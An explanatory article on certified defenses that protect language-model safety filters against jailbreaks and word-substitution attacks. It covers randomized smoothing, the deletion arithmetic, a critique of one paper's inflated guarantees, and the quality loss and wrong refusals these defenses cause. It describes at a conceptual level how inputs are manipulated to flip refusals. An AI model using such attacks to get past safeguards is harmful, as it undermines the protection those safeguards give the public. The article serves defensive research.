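# What provable defenses against manipulated inputs cost, and who will pay for them

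## What a provable defense promises and what it can cost

A provable defense, also called a certified defense, protects an AI model against manipulated inputs. It comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the input, up to a stated size, can alter a particular decision by the model, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers developed the idea around image classifiers in the late 2010s and have since applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, where the decision to protect is often a refusal. The methods that work on large models mostly damage the input on purpose and run the model many times, so they can make answers worse, turn away harmless requests, and use more computing and time than the undefended model. Whether anyone uses them outside research depends on how large these drawbacks are and who bears them.

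### How a small change flips a decision

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model turns the sequence of tokens into numbers and computes an output from them. The simplest case is a classifier, which outputs one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the model until it labels a large set of examples correctly, but does not ensure that it gives the same label to two texts that mean the same thing to a human reader.

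*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives a harmless example. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative labels a warm recommendation of a comedy about two funeral directors in a Welsh village positive, with 71% confidence. After five word substitutions, it labels the same review negative, with 51% confidence. "Belated" becomes "overdue", "belly laughs" becomes "belly laughing", "worth the wait" becomes "worth the waiting", one mention of "funeral directors" becomes "funerary directors", and "congratulations" becomes "felicitations". The edited review is a little stilted, but it still contains the words "highly recommended" and is clearly favorable.

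Vulnerability to manipulated inputs matters more when the model's decision is a safeguard than when it is the label on a film review. Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input designed to make such a model produce the forbidden content anyway. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats jailbreaks and manipulated images as parts of one robustness problem. The two are related, but jailbreaks are harder to defend against. Someone who tampers with an image usually wants the change to be invisible, while a person attempting a jailbreak is typically the user and has no one to hide it from. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the added text can be longer than the request itself, so a proof that covers only tiny changes is of little use against jailbreaks.

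### Tested defenses and proved ones

An empirical defense is supported by tests but not by proof. Its makers run the known attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden result. A failed attack tells the tester little about whether the next one will fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, cited a string of image defenses that stronger attacks had already broken. Kumar and colleagues describe the same pattern with text, where filters that look for improbable wording catch attacks made of gibberish, but other researchers then build attacks out of natural-looking sentences. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call such defenses "best response" strategies, because each one counters a particular attack and the attacker needs only one route that the defender has left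 open.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most defenses used with language models, including the training from human feedback that teaches chat models to refuse, still have no provable guarantee.

Testing cannot cover every possible change to an input because there are too many to try. Suppose a review has 100 words and each word has eight near-synonyms. There are about 2.5 trillion ways to swap exactly five words, and checking them all for that one review would take about 78 years at a thousand per second. A provable defense instead relies on an argument that covers every change in a stated set at once, including changes that no attacker has thought of yet.

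One way to build such an argument is to calculate, layer by layer, the full range of values that any altered input could produce in the network. If the whole range leads to the same label, the label is safe. These methods may fail to certify an input even when no successful attack on it exists. They also need computing time and memory that grow with the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that such formal verification still works only on small networks, though it gives a hopeful outlook for checking individual properties of much larger ones. The other way, smoothing, makes no assumptions about the model's internal workings, which is why most work on large models uses it.

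### What a certificate covers

Any such proof starts from a threat model, the set of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. For the film reviews, the attacker might be allowed to replace words but not add or remove any. For simplicity, each word counts as one token here. A certificate is the guarantee for one input. It specifies the protected decision and the changes it covers, for example "this review stays positive whichever three words an attacker replaces, and whatever the replacements are". The radius is the largest change the certificate covers, here three words. Five replacements flipped the label on the review of the Welsh comedy, so a sound method could have certified that classifier's decision on that review up to a radius of four at most.

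The threat model matters as much as the radius. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, so a radius of three there covers far more possible attacks than a radius of three that counts only substitutions.

A certificate applies to a single input, so a whole defense is measured by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the decision is both correct and guaranteed at a given radius. Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten reviews correctly. Of those nine, seven have a certificate of radius one or more, and four have one of radius three or more. Certified accuracy is then 70% at radius one and 40% at radius three. The misclassified review doesn't count toward certified accuracy at any radius, even if its certificate is large. Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, and it is meaningless without a stated radius.

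A wrong label can have a large certificate. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees that a decision will not change, not that it is correct or that the input is free of tampering. The doctored review could in principle have its own certificate that it stays negative. A classifier that called every review positive would have an unlimited radius on all of them and be useless. Researchers can detect such cases in a laboratory because they know the correct labels, but a company running the classifier on new reviews has no known labels to compare against.

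Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates may at present provide more "security theater" than security, because people hear "guaranteed" and stop worrying about everything outside the threat model. They acknowledge the reply that partial protection is better than none, but answer that the false confidence could cancel the gain. This seems to be a complaint more about how people present certificates than about the certificates themselves, but it is a fair one. A business that drops its other safeguards because of a proof about word replacement is worse off if an attacker adds a sentence instead.

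Guarantees for chat models have a further restriction. A chatbot produces open-ended text, and *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models (2026)* describes guaranteeing the whole generation process as still a challenge. The guarantee therefore usually covers a yes-or-no decision, often made by a guard filter, a separate classifier that decides whether a request or an answer may pass. It may also cover only one kind of error. Kumar and colleagues certify that an attacker cannot disguise a harmful request as a safe one, but they do not certify the reverse, arguing that no user would want a harmless request to look harmful. That is reasonable when the user writes the entire input, but less so when the input includes a web page or an email that somebody else wrote.

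### Smoothing in three steps

Smoothing makes many copies of the input and alters each one at random. For images, it adds random noise to the pixels. For text, it can change characters or delete tokens. If it deletes tokens, the retention rate is the share of tokens left in each copy. The model then runs on each copy separately, and the system decides by vote, choosing the most common result. The designer can set a vote threshold, which is the share of copies that must agree before the system acts on the result. When the vote is too close, the system may abstain.

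The film review shows why this can yield a proof. The original and the doctored version differ in five words. Suppose smoothing deletes most of the words in each copy. Any copy that has lost all five changed words could have come from either version, so the model must treat it the same way in both cases. The attacker can influence only the copies that keep at least one of the five. If "positive" wins the vote on the original by more than those copies could overturn, it also wins on the doctored version. This holds whichever five words the attacker picked, whatever replaced them, and however the model works. Huang and colleagues extend the same reasoning to inserted and removed words, because deletion can reduce texts of different lengths to the same remaining words.

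A long text has too many possible altered copies to run them all, so the system draws a random sample and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The designer sets the permitted chance of error in advance. Cohen and colleagues also distinguish returning a verdict, which takes a modest number of copies, from calculating a radius for that verdict, which takes far more. A company could certify a set of test inputs once and run only the smaller vote in daily service. It would then know the certified accuracy of its system, but not the radius for any particular customer's request.

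The method came from work on images. Cohen and colleagues credit Lecuyer and colleagues with proposing it as a provable defense, and Li and colleagues with proving a stronger guarantee. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper then proved the largest radius that the vote alone can justify under the standard bell-curve noise. The method did not carry over directly to text, because a small random number can be added to a pixel's brightness but not to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the theory had to be reworked for a discrete vocabulary. Researchers did this first for text classifiers. In the autumn of 2023, Robey, Wong and colleagues applied smoothing to chat models in *SMOOTHLLM*, using random changes to characters. The same autumn, Kumar and colleagues published a related method called erase-and-check, which systematically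 erases tokens and passes each shortened version to a safety filter.

Those papers and the models they used are now dated, but later work continues their approach. *AdaptDel* adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) garbles each copy and then repairs it, for instance by paraphrasing, before the model runs.

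Some defenses in this family are not provable in the full sense, because their theorems depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. The theorem in *SMOOTHLLM* assumes that an attack stops working once a fixed number of its characters change. The theorem of Lin and colleagues assumes that the model refuses each altered copy of the attack with a probability sufficiently above one half. Both proofs are sound, but their assumptions can be checked only against attacks that already exist. These two defenses are therefore closer to empirical defenses than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

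### The four costs and who pays them

Robey and colleagues remark that a model that never answered would be perfectly safe from jailbreaks. For a model that does answer, the questions are how well it serves ordinary users who are not attacking it, called its benign performance, and what resources are needed to maintain that performance.

The answers get worse because the defense damages the input. Lin and colleagues note that a model is not trained on such garbled prompts, so its responses to them are hard to predict. Even for a plain classifier, altering the input more heavily allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy on inputs no attacker has changed.

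Wrong refusals, in which the system declines a harmless request, should be counted separately because they leave the user with nothing. Erase-and-check flags a request if the filter classifies any shortened version as harmful, so each additional version adds another chance of a false alarm. If a system declines to answer when a vote is close, those abstentions belong in the same count.

Every copy needs a run of the model, which adds both computing and delay. Because the copies are independent, Cullen and colleagues observe, a company can spread them over as many processors as it likes, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. With fewer processors the wait grows, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness (2024)* names time as the main weakness of smoothing in real applications. Using fewer copies reduces both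 computing and delay, but it makes the vote less certain and so leads to more abstentions.

The company that runs the defense is the first to pay for the computing. This may be the provider, which supplies the model, or the deployer, which builds it into a product or service. A provider can pass its share on through higher prices. A deployer may also lose customers who tire of slow replies and needless refusals. Users wait longer, get poorer answers and have some requests go unanswered, usually without knowing that a defense is the reason.

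Going without a defense also has a cost, which can fall on people who have no part in these arrangements. Someone who loses their savings to a fraud written with the help of a jailbroken model may never have used the model or heard of the company behind it. Unless a court, a regulator or an insurer makes the provider or the deployer pay for that loss, neither has to count it when deciding whether a defense is worth buying.

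## How much of the input must be destroyed to obtain a guarantee

With smoothing by deletion, the radius depends on how much text the system deletes from each copy, and a short calculation shows how much deletion a given radius requires. To protect a majority vote against five replaced words, the system must delete more than 87% of the text before passing it to the model. Anyone can use the same calculation to check a published guarantee, and at least one from 2026 fails the check.

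### From missing words to a safe majority

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) proved the deletion certificate for images, deleting random pixels instead of random tokens. The proof is the same for replaced tokens.

Suppose the system keeps each token with probability k, the retention rate, and an attacker replaces r tokens. A copy loses any particular replaced token with probability 1 − k, so it loses all of them with probability ρ (rho) = (1 − k)^r. As with the film review, the attacker can influence only the other copies, a share of 1 − ρ. Nobody knows how the model will react to those, so the proof assumes that every one of them that voted correctly now votes wrongly, which is the worst case.

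If a share p of the copies gives the right verdict on the original text, then at least p − (1 − ρ) of them still give it on the doctored text. The right verdict keeps its majority when

p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

With a retention rate of 10% and five replaced words, ρ is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%, so the attacker can influence the other 41% of the copies. If 95% of the copies were originally right, at least 54% remain right and the verdict is safe. If only 90% were right, the guaranteed share is 49% and there is no certificate.

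The defense must delete most of the text even if the model is perfect. If the model classifies every copy of the original correctly, p is 1 and the condition becomes ρ > 1/2, so more than half of the copies must omit every replaced token. The table shows how low the retention rate must be.

| Replaced tokens | Retention rate if all copies are right | Retention rate if 90% of copies are right | Average words left of 200 if all copies are right |
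|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 50% | below 40% | under 100 |
| 2 | below 29.3% | below 22.5% | about 58 |
| 5 | below 12.9% | below 9.7% | about 26 |
| 10 | below 6.7% | below 5.0% | about 13 |
| 20 | below 3.4% | below 2.5% | about 7 |

When a guarantee covers more than a few changed tokens, each copy can keep at most roughly 69% of the text divided by the number of those tokens, even with a perfect model. Doubling that number therefore halves the text each copy can keep. A system that keeps a fixed number of words, as Levine and Feizi did with pixels, can keep slightly less. For a 100-word review with five replaced words, keeping 12 words leaves 52% of the copies untouched, but keeping 13 leaves 49%, which is short of the majority the guarantee requires.

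Images tolerate losing most of their input better than text does, because neighboring pixels largely repeat each other and neighboring words seldom do. On small pictures of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels, less than 6%. The vote was still correct about 97% of the time, and the median guarantee covered changes to any eight pixels. When they kept only five pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%.

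*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves that the guarantees in the table are the best possible when only the vote share p is known. For any observed share, the paper constructs a model that produces exactly those votes on the original text and gives the wrong verdict on every copy that contains one of the attacker's tokens. Smoothing cannot rule that model out, so a larger radius requires either more information about the model being defended or a narrower threat model.

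Chen and colleagues also considered replacing the deleted tokens with random ones instead of blanking them. At the same vote share, this gives a radius at least as large, but the advantage shrinks toward zero as the vocabulary grows, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens.

### The formula for noise on images

For images smoothed with random noise, the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved, in the case of a majority vote, is

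R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, measured as its standard deviation, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the area under the curve lies. The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The radius is 1.28σ when 90% of the copies are right, 2.33σ when 99% are, and 3.09σ when 99.9% are.

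A designer can thus enlarge an image certificate by adding more noise or using a model that is right more often, and the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1. With deletion, the radius is limited even for a perfect model. At a retention rate of 10%, a model that is right on 90% of the copies gets a radius of four tokens, and one that is right on 99% or even 100% gets six. This is because a small change to an image shifts every noisy copy only a little, and the noise mostly hides it, while a replaced word is either deleted from a copy or remains in full.

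Some safety filters read a picture and its accompanying text together. For these filters, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations* (2026) combines the two calculations into one certificate that covers changed tokens and changed pixels at the same time.

### Requests with only a few telling words

The table is based on the assumption that a model can still judge a text from what is left of it, which is often impossible with a short harmful request. Chen and colleagues define K for each request as the smallest number of words whose removal leaves nothing harmful in it. An attacker who changes all K words has made the request harmless, so there is no point in a radius of K or more.

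K also limits the vote. A copy loses all K words with probability (1 − k)^K, and a sensible filter lets such a copy pass. The share of copies that flag the request therefore cannot exceed 1 − (1 − k)^K. Putting this into the deletion certificate gives a stricter condition for a majority vote:

(1 − k)^r − (1 − k)^K > 1/2.

For a single replaced token, the left side is at most 0.385 when K = 3 and 0.472 when K = 4, whatever the retention rate. It first exceeds one half at K = 5, with a retention rate of about a third. In general, the harmful meaning must be spread over more than four times as many words as the attacker may replace.

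Chen and colleagues estimated K by hand for 50 harmful requests from a standard test set and found an average of about three. A majority vote over partly deleted copies therefore cannot certify a typical request in that set against even one replaced word, unless the filter also flags harmless fragments, which would produce wrong refusals. Chen and colleagues report an average radius of about two tokens for a filter built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but at a vote threshold of about five copies in 100,000. When they recalculated some of their radii at thresholds of 10% and 50%, the average fell to zero.

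Repetition helps, as the condition predicts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the average K rose to nearly 16. With a filter built on Llama 3, another 2024 model, and a quarter of the tokens masked, repetition raised the average radius from 1.4 to 6.8 tokens at the same very low threshold. A majority vote would allow a radius of about three. Real prompts seldom contain such exact repetition, but a long text may well contain the same evidence in several places.

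### Three different claims called guarantees

The deletion certificate is a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every replacement within its radius. Papers on jailbreaks also use "guarantee" for two weaker claims.

Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for attack texts that are "k-unstable", meaning that changing k characters is enough to stop them. Here k is a number of characters, not the retention rate. Given k, their theorem can be used to calculate how often the defense succeeds. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 are the attacker's, and the system randomly changes 24 in each copy. On average, ten of the changes hit the attack text. If k is eight, each copy has about an 86% chance of defeating the attack, and a vote over ten copies succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The formula is correct, but the 99.9% figure is only as reliable as the assumption that k is eight.

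Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real attacks stop working once a particular number of characters, k, is changed. They changed more and more characters in existing attack texts and measured how often the attacks still worked on two models from 2023, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attack success rate declined gradually rather than dropping to zero at a particular k, and in one fitted curve for Llama 2 it leveled off at 1.3%.

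They therefore propose a softer assumption, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. Both k and ε come from measurements. On that Llama 2 curve, changing six characters is enough to bring the attack's success rate below 5%. In the example above, with k still at eight, an ε of 5% lowers the guaranteed success of the ten-copy vote only from about 99.9% to 99.6%.

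This is more realistic than the original assumption, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra still assume that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies. An attack designed to keep working after characters are changed would have a different curve, and the calculated percentage would no longer apply. They also found that the sturdier of their two attack types required a larger k for the same ε.

The other weaker claim concerns only the noise in the vote. Lin and colleagues start from an assumed refusal rate per copy, α, and ask when a majority of N copies will refuse with probability at least 1 − ε. Their answer is

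α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For a 95% chance of success, ten copies require a refusal rate of at least 89% per copy, and 100 copies require 62%. This result is correct, but it would also hold for coin tosses. A worst-case certificate based on sampling includes a similar step, because it has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. The formula does not determine how far an attacker can lower α, which a buyer of the defense needs to know.

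Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by assuming that α rises by at least a fixed amount with each additional percent of the prompt that the system garbles. They call this slope a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz condition limits how fast a quantity can change and does not require it to rise. The slope would have to come from tests on known attacks, as k does.

### Checking a published radius

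A reader can check a deletion certificate using the retention rate and the claimed radius. If the deleted share (one minus the retention rate) raised to the power of the radius is one half or less, no majority vote can support the claim, however good the model is.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, published in February 2026, proposes Certified Semantic Smoothing, a method that leaves the fixed parts of a prompt alone, hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, and trains the model to work with the gaps. The paper recommends keeping 70% of the user's tokens, and reports a median radius of eight tokens at that rate. With the other 30% deleted, ρ is 0.3 for one replaced token, which is already less than one half, and about 0.00007 for eight.

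The paper's own proof leads to the same objection. It uses the margin, which is the share of copies voting for the winning verdict minus the share voting for the runner-up. An attacker can move up to 1 − ρ of the votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the proof correctly concludes that the margin must exceed 2(1 − ρ). At 70% retention and one replaced token, the margin would have to exceed 1.4, but it cannot be larger than 1.

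The theorem printed above the proof has a different condition, that the margin must exceed 1 − 2ρ. The proof ends with the claim that substituting ρ "yields the inequality in the theorem", but it doesn't. With two possible verdicts, the printed condition amounts to p − (1 − ρ) > 0, which ensures that some correct votes survive but not that they form a majority.

The paper also contains a counterexample to its own theorem. To show that the bound cannot be improved, it describes a model that changes its verdict whenever the input contains a certain trigger token. Suppose this model classifies every copy of the original text correctly, and an attacker inserts one trigger. At 70% retention, 70% of the copies contain the trigger and are misclassified, so the verdict flips. Yet the model had a margin of 1, and the printed condition requires only a margin above 0.4.

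The table compares the reported radii with the most that the proof allows if every copy of the original text gets the right verdict.

| Retention rate | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

Even the mistaken condition does not produce the reported figures. At 70% retention, a radius of eight would need a margin above 0.99987. With the paper's 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence level, even a unanimous vote establishes a margin of only 0.99986. The algorithm as printed could therefore return a radius of at most seven, so the median could not be eight. The paper also reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens at the same retention rate, which would require well over 100 million copies per prompt.

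The paper shows other signs of haste. Its text gives SmoothLLM's average radius as 2.10 tokens, but in its results table 2.10 is that method's delay in seconds.

None of this affects the results of the paper's attack tests. On Llama 3, the defense cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. That is a good result for an empirical defense, but it is not a guarantee. A certificate for eight tokens under a majority vote would require the system to keep less than 8.3% of the user's text, which is below the lowest rate the paper tried.

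### What newer methods change in the arithmetic

Newer methods try to certify a larger radius for the same number of deleted words. One approach considers how different each replacement is from the original. The deletion certificate treats every replaced token as equally dangerous, whether "belated" becomes "overdue" or something unrelated. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines random selection of tokens with bell-curve noise added to the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens. Its certificate covers up to a certain number of changed tokens, provided the embedding of each moves no more than a certain distance.

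A simplified calculation, not the paper's own formula, shows how much this can help. Suppose the system keeps 70% of the tokens and the attacker replaces one, moving its embedding by half the standard deviation of the noise. The noise hides most of that difference, so at most 20% of the votes can change among the copies that keep the token. The attacker can therefore influence about 14% of all votes, compared with 70% under plain deletion, and a perfect model would easily keep its majority.

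The gain disappears if the replacement is far from the original. At a distance of four standard deviations, up to 95% of the votes in those copies can change. The method therefore suits a threat model in which attackers must stay close to the original wording, as someone disguising a film review might, but a person attempting a jailbreak doesn't need to. To cover text added at the end of a prompt, the method reserves space there and fills it with dummy tokens in advance, so that an addition counts as a replacement. The length of that space is part of the threat model.

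*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes the formula. Its system masks random words, fills the gaps with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning differs from the main group's. The margin must then exceed 2γ(1 − ρ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 representing how well the synonyms restore the meaning. With γ = 1, this is the ordinary deletion certificate. With γ = 1/2, a perfect model would have an unlimited radius at any retention rate above 0% and below 100%, as long as some copies miss all the replaced words. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on γ, but the main text gives no value for it or for the share of masked words.

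*CluCERT* replaces each deleted word with a synonym. If the attacker chose the deleted word, the synonym can carry a trace of the attack into a copy that the deletion proof would treat as untouched. The guarantee seems to need an additional assumption about which words an attacker would choose.

The radius also applies to a shortened text. Before any masking, a language model picks out the most important words and drops the rest. Changing the full text could change that selection, so a radius of three words in the shortened text may not protect against three changed words in what the user wrote. The gains over plain masking are modest. With GPT-3.5, now an old model, Wang and colleagues report average radii of 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on mathematics problems. Plain masking with the same shortening step gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

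AdaptDel, the method of Huang and colleagues, keeps the worst-case guarantee. Beyond a certain text length, its deletion rate rises with length so that every copy has about the same number of words left. If the average text has 200 words and the system deletes 90% of them, 20 remain. AdaptDel would delete 98% of a 1,000-word text, which also leaves about 20. This raises the largest radius a perfect model can have for replaced words from six to 34. Short texts keep the ordinary deletion rate because a lower one could leave them with no certificate.

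The certificate also covers added and removed words, but these complicate the proof. An attacker who changes the length of a text also changes its deletion rate, so the calculation has to compare two rates. A fixed rate makes the calculation simpler. If the system deletes a fixed 90% of the text and reaches the right verdict on 95% of the copies, its final verdict is safe against five words being replaced, six added or 21 removed. Removing words is the weakest attack because it puts nothing new into any copy.

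Huang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, including spam detection and restaurant reviews, with an older text classifier called RoBERTa. The average radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and most of the gain came from long texts. They also report that the number of altered texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This increase corresponds to only about four to six more replaced tokens, because each additional token multiplies the count by the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000, and by roughly the number of places where the token could go.

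## Measuring the loss in answer quality

Published estimates of how much smoothing harms ordinary answers differ widely. SmoothLLM lowered one model's score by about six percentage points on one test and halved another model's score on a different test. Much of the difference arises because some tests can detect far more damage than others. A system can avoid most of the loss by voting on the altered copies and then answering the original prompt, but the guarantee then covers only refusals, not the content of the answers.

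### A fair comparison

A fair measurement compares the same model's answers to the same prompts with and without the defense, prompt by prompt. IFEval, for example, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on capital letters. If the defense spoils 60 answers that were right and fixes 40 that were wrong, the net loss is 20 answers, or 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is about the square root of the 100 answers that changed, or 10 answers, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from zero to seven points. On a test of this size, a reported loss of two or three points is weak evidence that the defense lowers answer quality.

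The defended run must also use the same model, retention rate, number of copies and vote threshold as the claimed guarantee. Otherwise a paper can take its safety figures from a strong setting and its quality figures from a mild one. Robey and colleagues chose their headline attack results from settings that altered up to 20% of characters, but they reported question-answering scores only up to 5%. Wang and colleagues measured CluCERT's certified radius on GPT-3.5 and its ordinary accuracy on Vicuna. With the defense, Vicuna labeled 91.0% of short film reviews and 84.3% of news items correctly, compared with 84.2% and 82.3% under plain masking. Filling the gaps with synonyms evidently lowers accuracy less than leaving them unfilled, but without a score for the undefended model, readers can't calculate how much accuracy either method loses.

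The test should include code, mathematics and formatting instructions. A model can often guess a garbled word in conversation from its context, but it cannot guess a garbled digit in a sum or a missing variable name in a program. The test should also include long inputs, where the answer may depend on a few words in one place. If the answer depends on four particular words and the system keeps 10% of the text in each copy, only one copy in 10,000 contains all four.

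Results in English may not carry over to other languages. SmoothLLM takes its replacement characters from a list of 100 English letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces. In Chinese, where a single character can be a whole word, each replacement destroys more meaning. A radius counted in tokens also covers fewer words in languages whose words break into more tokens. The tests cited below are almost entirely in English and none is a coding test, so they probably understate the loss for programmers and people who write in other languages.

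The prompts should also include harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because a defense is most likely to wrongly refuse these.

### Why multiple-choice tests show a small loss

The best-known early figures, now dated, come from the 2023 work on SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues tested the defense on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters altered in each copy, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

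These losses look small partly because guessing alone scores 50% on PIQA. Llama 2 was only 26.7 points above that level, and it lost 6.4 of them, or 24%. In general, the share of a model's lead over guessing that the defense removes is

(U − D) / (U − G),

where U is the undefended score, D is the defended score and G is the score from guessing.

The PIQA figures also come from the milder of two ways to alter the text, replacing one continuous stretch of characters. When Robey and colleagues scattered the replacements through the prompt, Llama 2 scored 64.3%, losing 46% of its margin over random guessing.

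The same correction for guessing also matters on their other two tests. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, Llama 2 fell from 33.8% to 25.6% under the milder alteration. The drop is only eight points, but it removes 93% of the model's lead over guessing. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a statement is toxic, the undefended models scored 51.6% and 52.9%, barely better than a coin toss. Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on these two tests as particularly close, but the undefended scores were already near the level of guessing, which left little room for a drop.

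On multiple-choice questions, a majority vote across the altered copies can also correct errors in individual answers. With scattered replacements, Llama 2's PIQA score rose from 55.1% with two copies to 64.3% with 20. Robey and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better estimate of the majority vote, which suggests that they took the vote on the answers themselves. Open-ended answers cannot be combined this way. When a user asks for a letter or a summary, SmoothLLM returns the response to a single altered copy, including any errors the alteration caused.

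### Why instruction following shows a large one

Lin and colleagues compared several defenses on IFEval in May 2026, but used older models. With SmoothLLM, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B (2024) and from 63.2% to 44.0% on GPT-3.5. IFEval requires written replies, so models can't guess from a list of answers and voting doesn't average out their errors. The score therefore reflects more of the loss in quality.

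IFEval also depends on exact wording. Suppose a 200-character prompt contains a 20-character phrase that sets the format of the answer. If SmoothLLM scatters ten replacements through the prompt, about a third of the copies keep the phrase intact. If it replaces ten consecutive characters, about 85% do. A model can often make sense of a damaged phrase, but if it misses the instruction, the whole answer counts as wrong. On PIQA, by contrast, a misspelled word may not change which of the two options is more sensible.

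Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, found a similar loss when they compared SmoothLLM with their own method. When SmoothLLM altered 10% of the characters, Vicuna's IFEval score fell from 47% to 24%. On AlpacaEval, in which a second model picks the better of Vicuna's answer and a reference answer, Vicuna's share of wins fell from 61.5% to 27.8%.

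Such scores are comparable only within one paper. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) also reports AlpacaEval scores for Vicuna, which fell from 86.9% to 58.7% with SmoothLLM. The judge and reference answers were different from those used by Hase and colleagues, so even the undefended model scored 25 points higher than in their test.

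### Rewriting the copies instead of garbling them

If garbled text causes the loss, altering prompts in ways that keep their meaning should reduce it. Ji and colleagues' SemanticSmooth does this by having the model itself rewrite each copy. The model can correct the spelling, change the tense, swap in synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase or reformat the prompt. Vicuna's IFEval score fell from 46.8% to 30.7% when the system chose among these operations at random, but only to 44.2% when a small trained network chose the operation to suit the prompt. The network tended to choose light edits, such as spelling correction, for harmless prompts and heavier ones, such as summaries, for attacks.

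Ji and colleagues trained this network partly on 50 other prompts from IFEval, which probably inflated the result. On AlpacaEval, which they did not use in training, Vicuna's score fell only from 86.9% to 84.4%, so most of the improvement seems real. Llama 2's score fell further, from 44.7% to 31.1% on IFEval. Spelling correction alone lowered its score by 15 points, perhaps because the model was bad at the rewriting.

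DR-Smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, garbles each copy and then repairs it with the same seven operations. In one of their examples, Vicuna had to write a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. It began the letter with a capital "I" and failed the test when given a garbled copy of the prompt, but wrote in lowercase and passed when given a repaired copy. The table gives their IFEval scores in percent.

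| Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 36.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 19.8 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 44.0 |
| SemanticSmooth, trained choice | 35.4 | 30.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 |
| DR-Smoothing, random choice | 30.5 | 28.7 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| DR-Smoothing, trained choice | 36.7 | 33.6 | 58.0 | 61.2 |

When the choice of repairs was trained, Qwen2.5 lost 3.6 points instead of 30.3, and GPT-3.5 lost 2.0 instead of 19.2. SemanticSmooth, which rewrites the input without garbling it first, already has most of DR-Smoothing's advantage over SmoothLLM.

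Neither method certifies a radius, though repair is in principle compatible with a certificate. If a system deletes words at random and repairs each copy using only the words that are left, a copy that has lost all of the attacker's words stays free of their influence after the repair. Better repair would let the model judge more copies correctly, but the system would still have to delete just as much text. Lin and colleagues report settings in which they alter 5% or 10% of the prompt, which is far too little for a certificate. Their small losses in answer quality are for an empirical defense, and a certified defense would lose more.

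### The price at the retention a certificate needs

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* gives a rough idea of that larger loss. It reports how Certified Semantic Smoothing affects scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, at each retention rate. The model was Llama-3-8B, released in 2024 and further trained to read text with gaps. The table also shows the largest radius that a majority vote could certify if the model judged the safety of every copy correctly.

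| Retention rate | MMLU score | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 1 |
| 40% | 62.4% | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3% | 0 |

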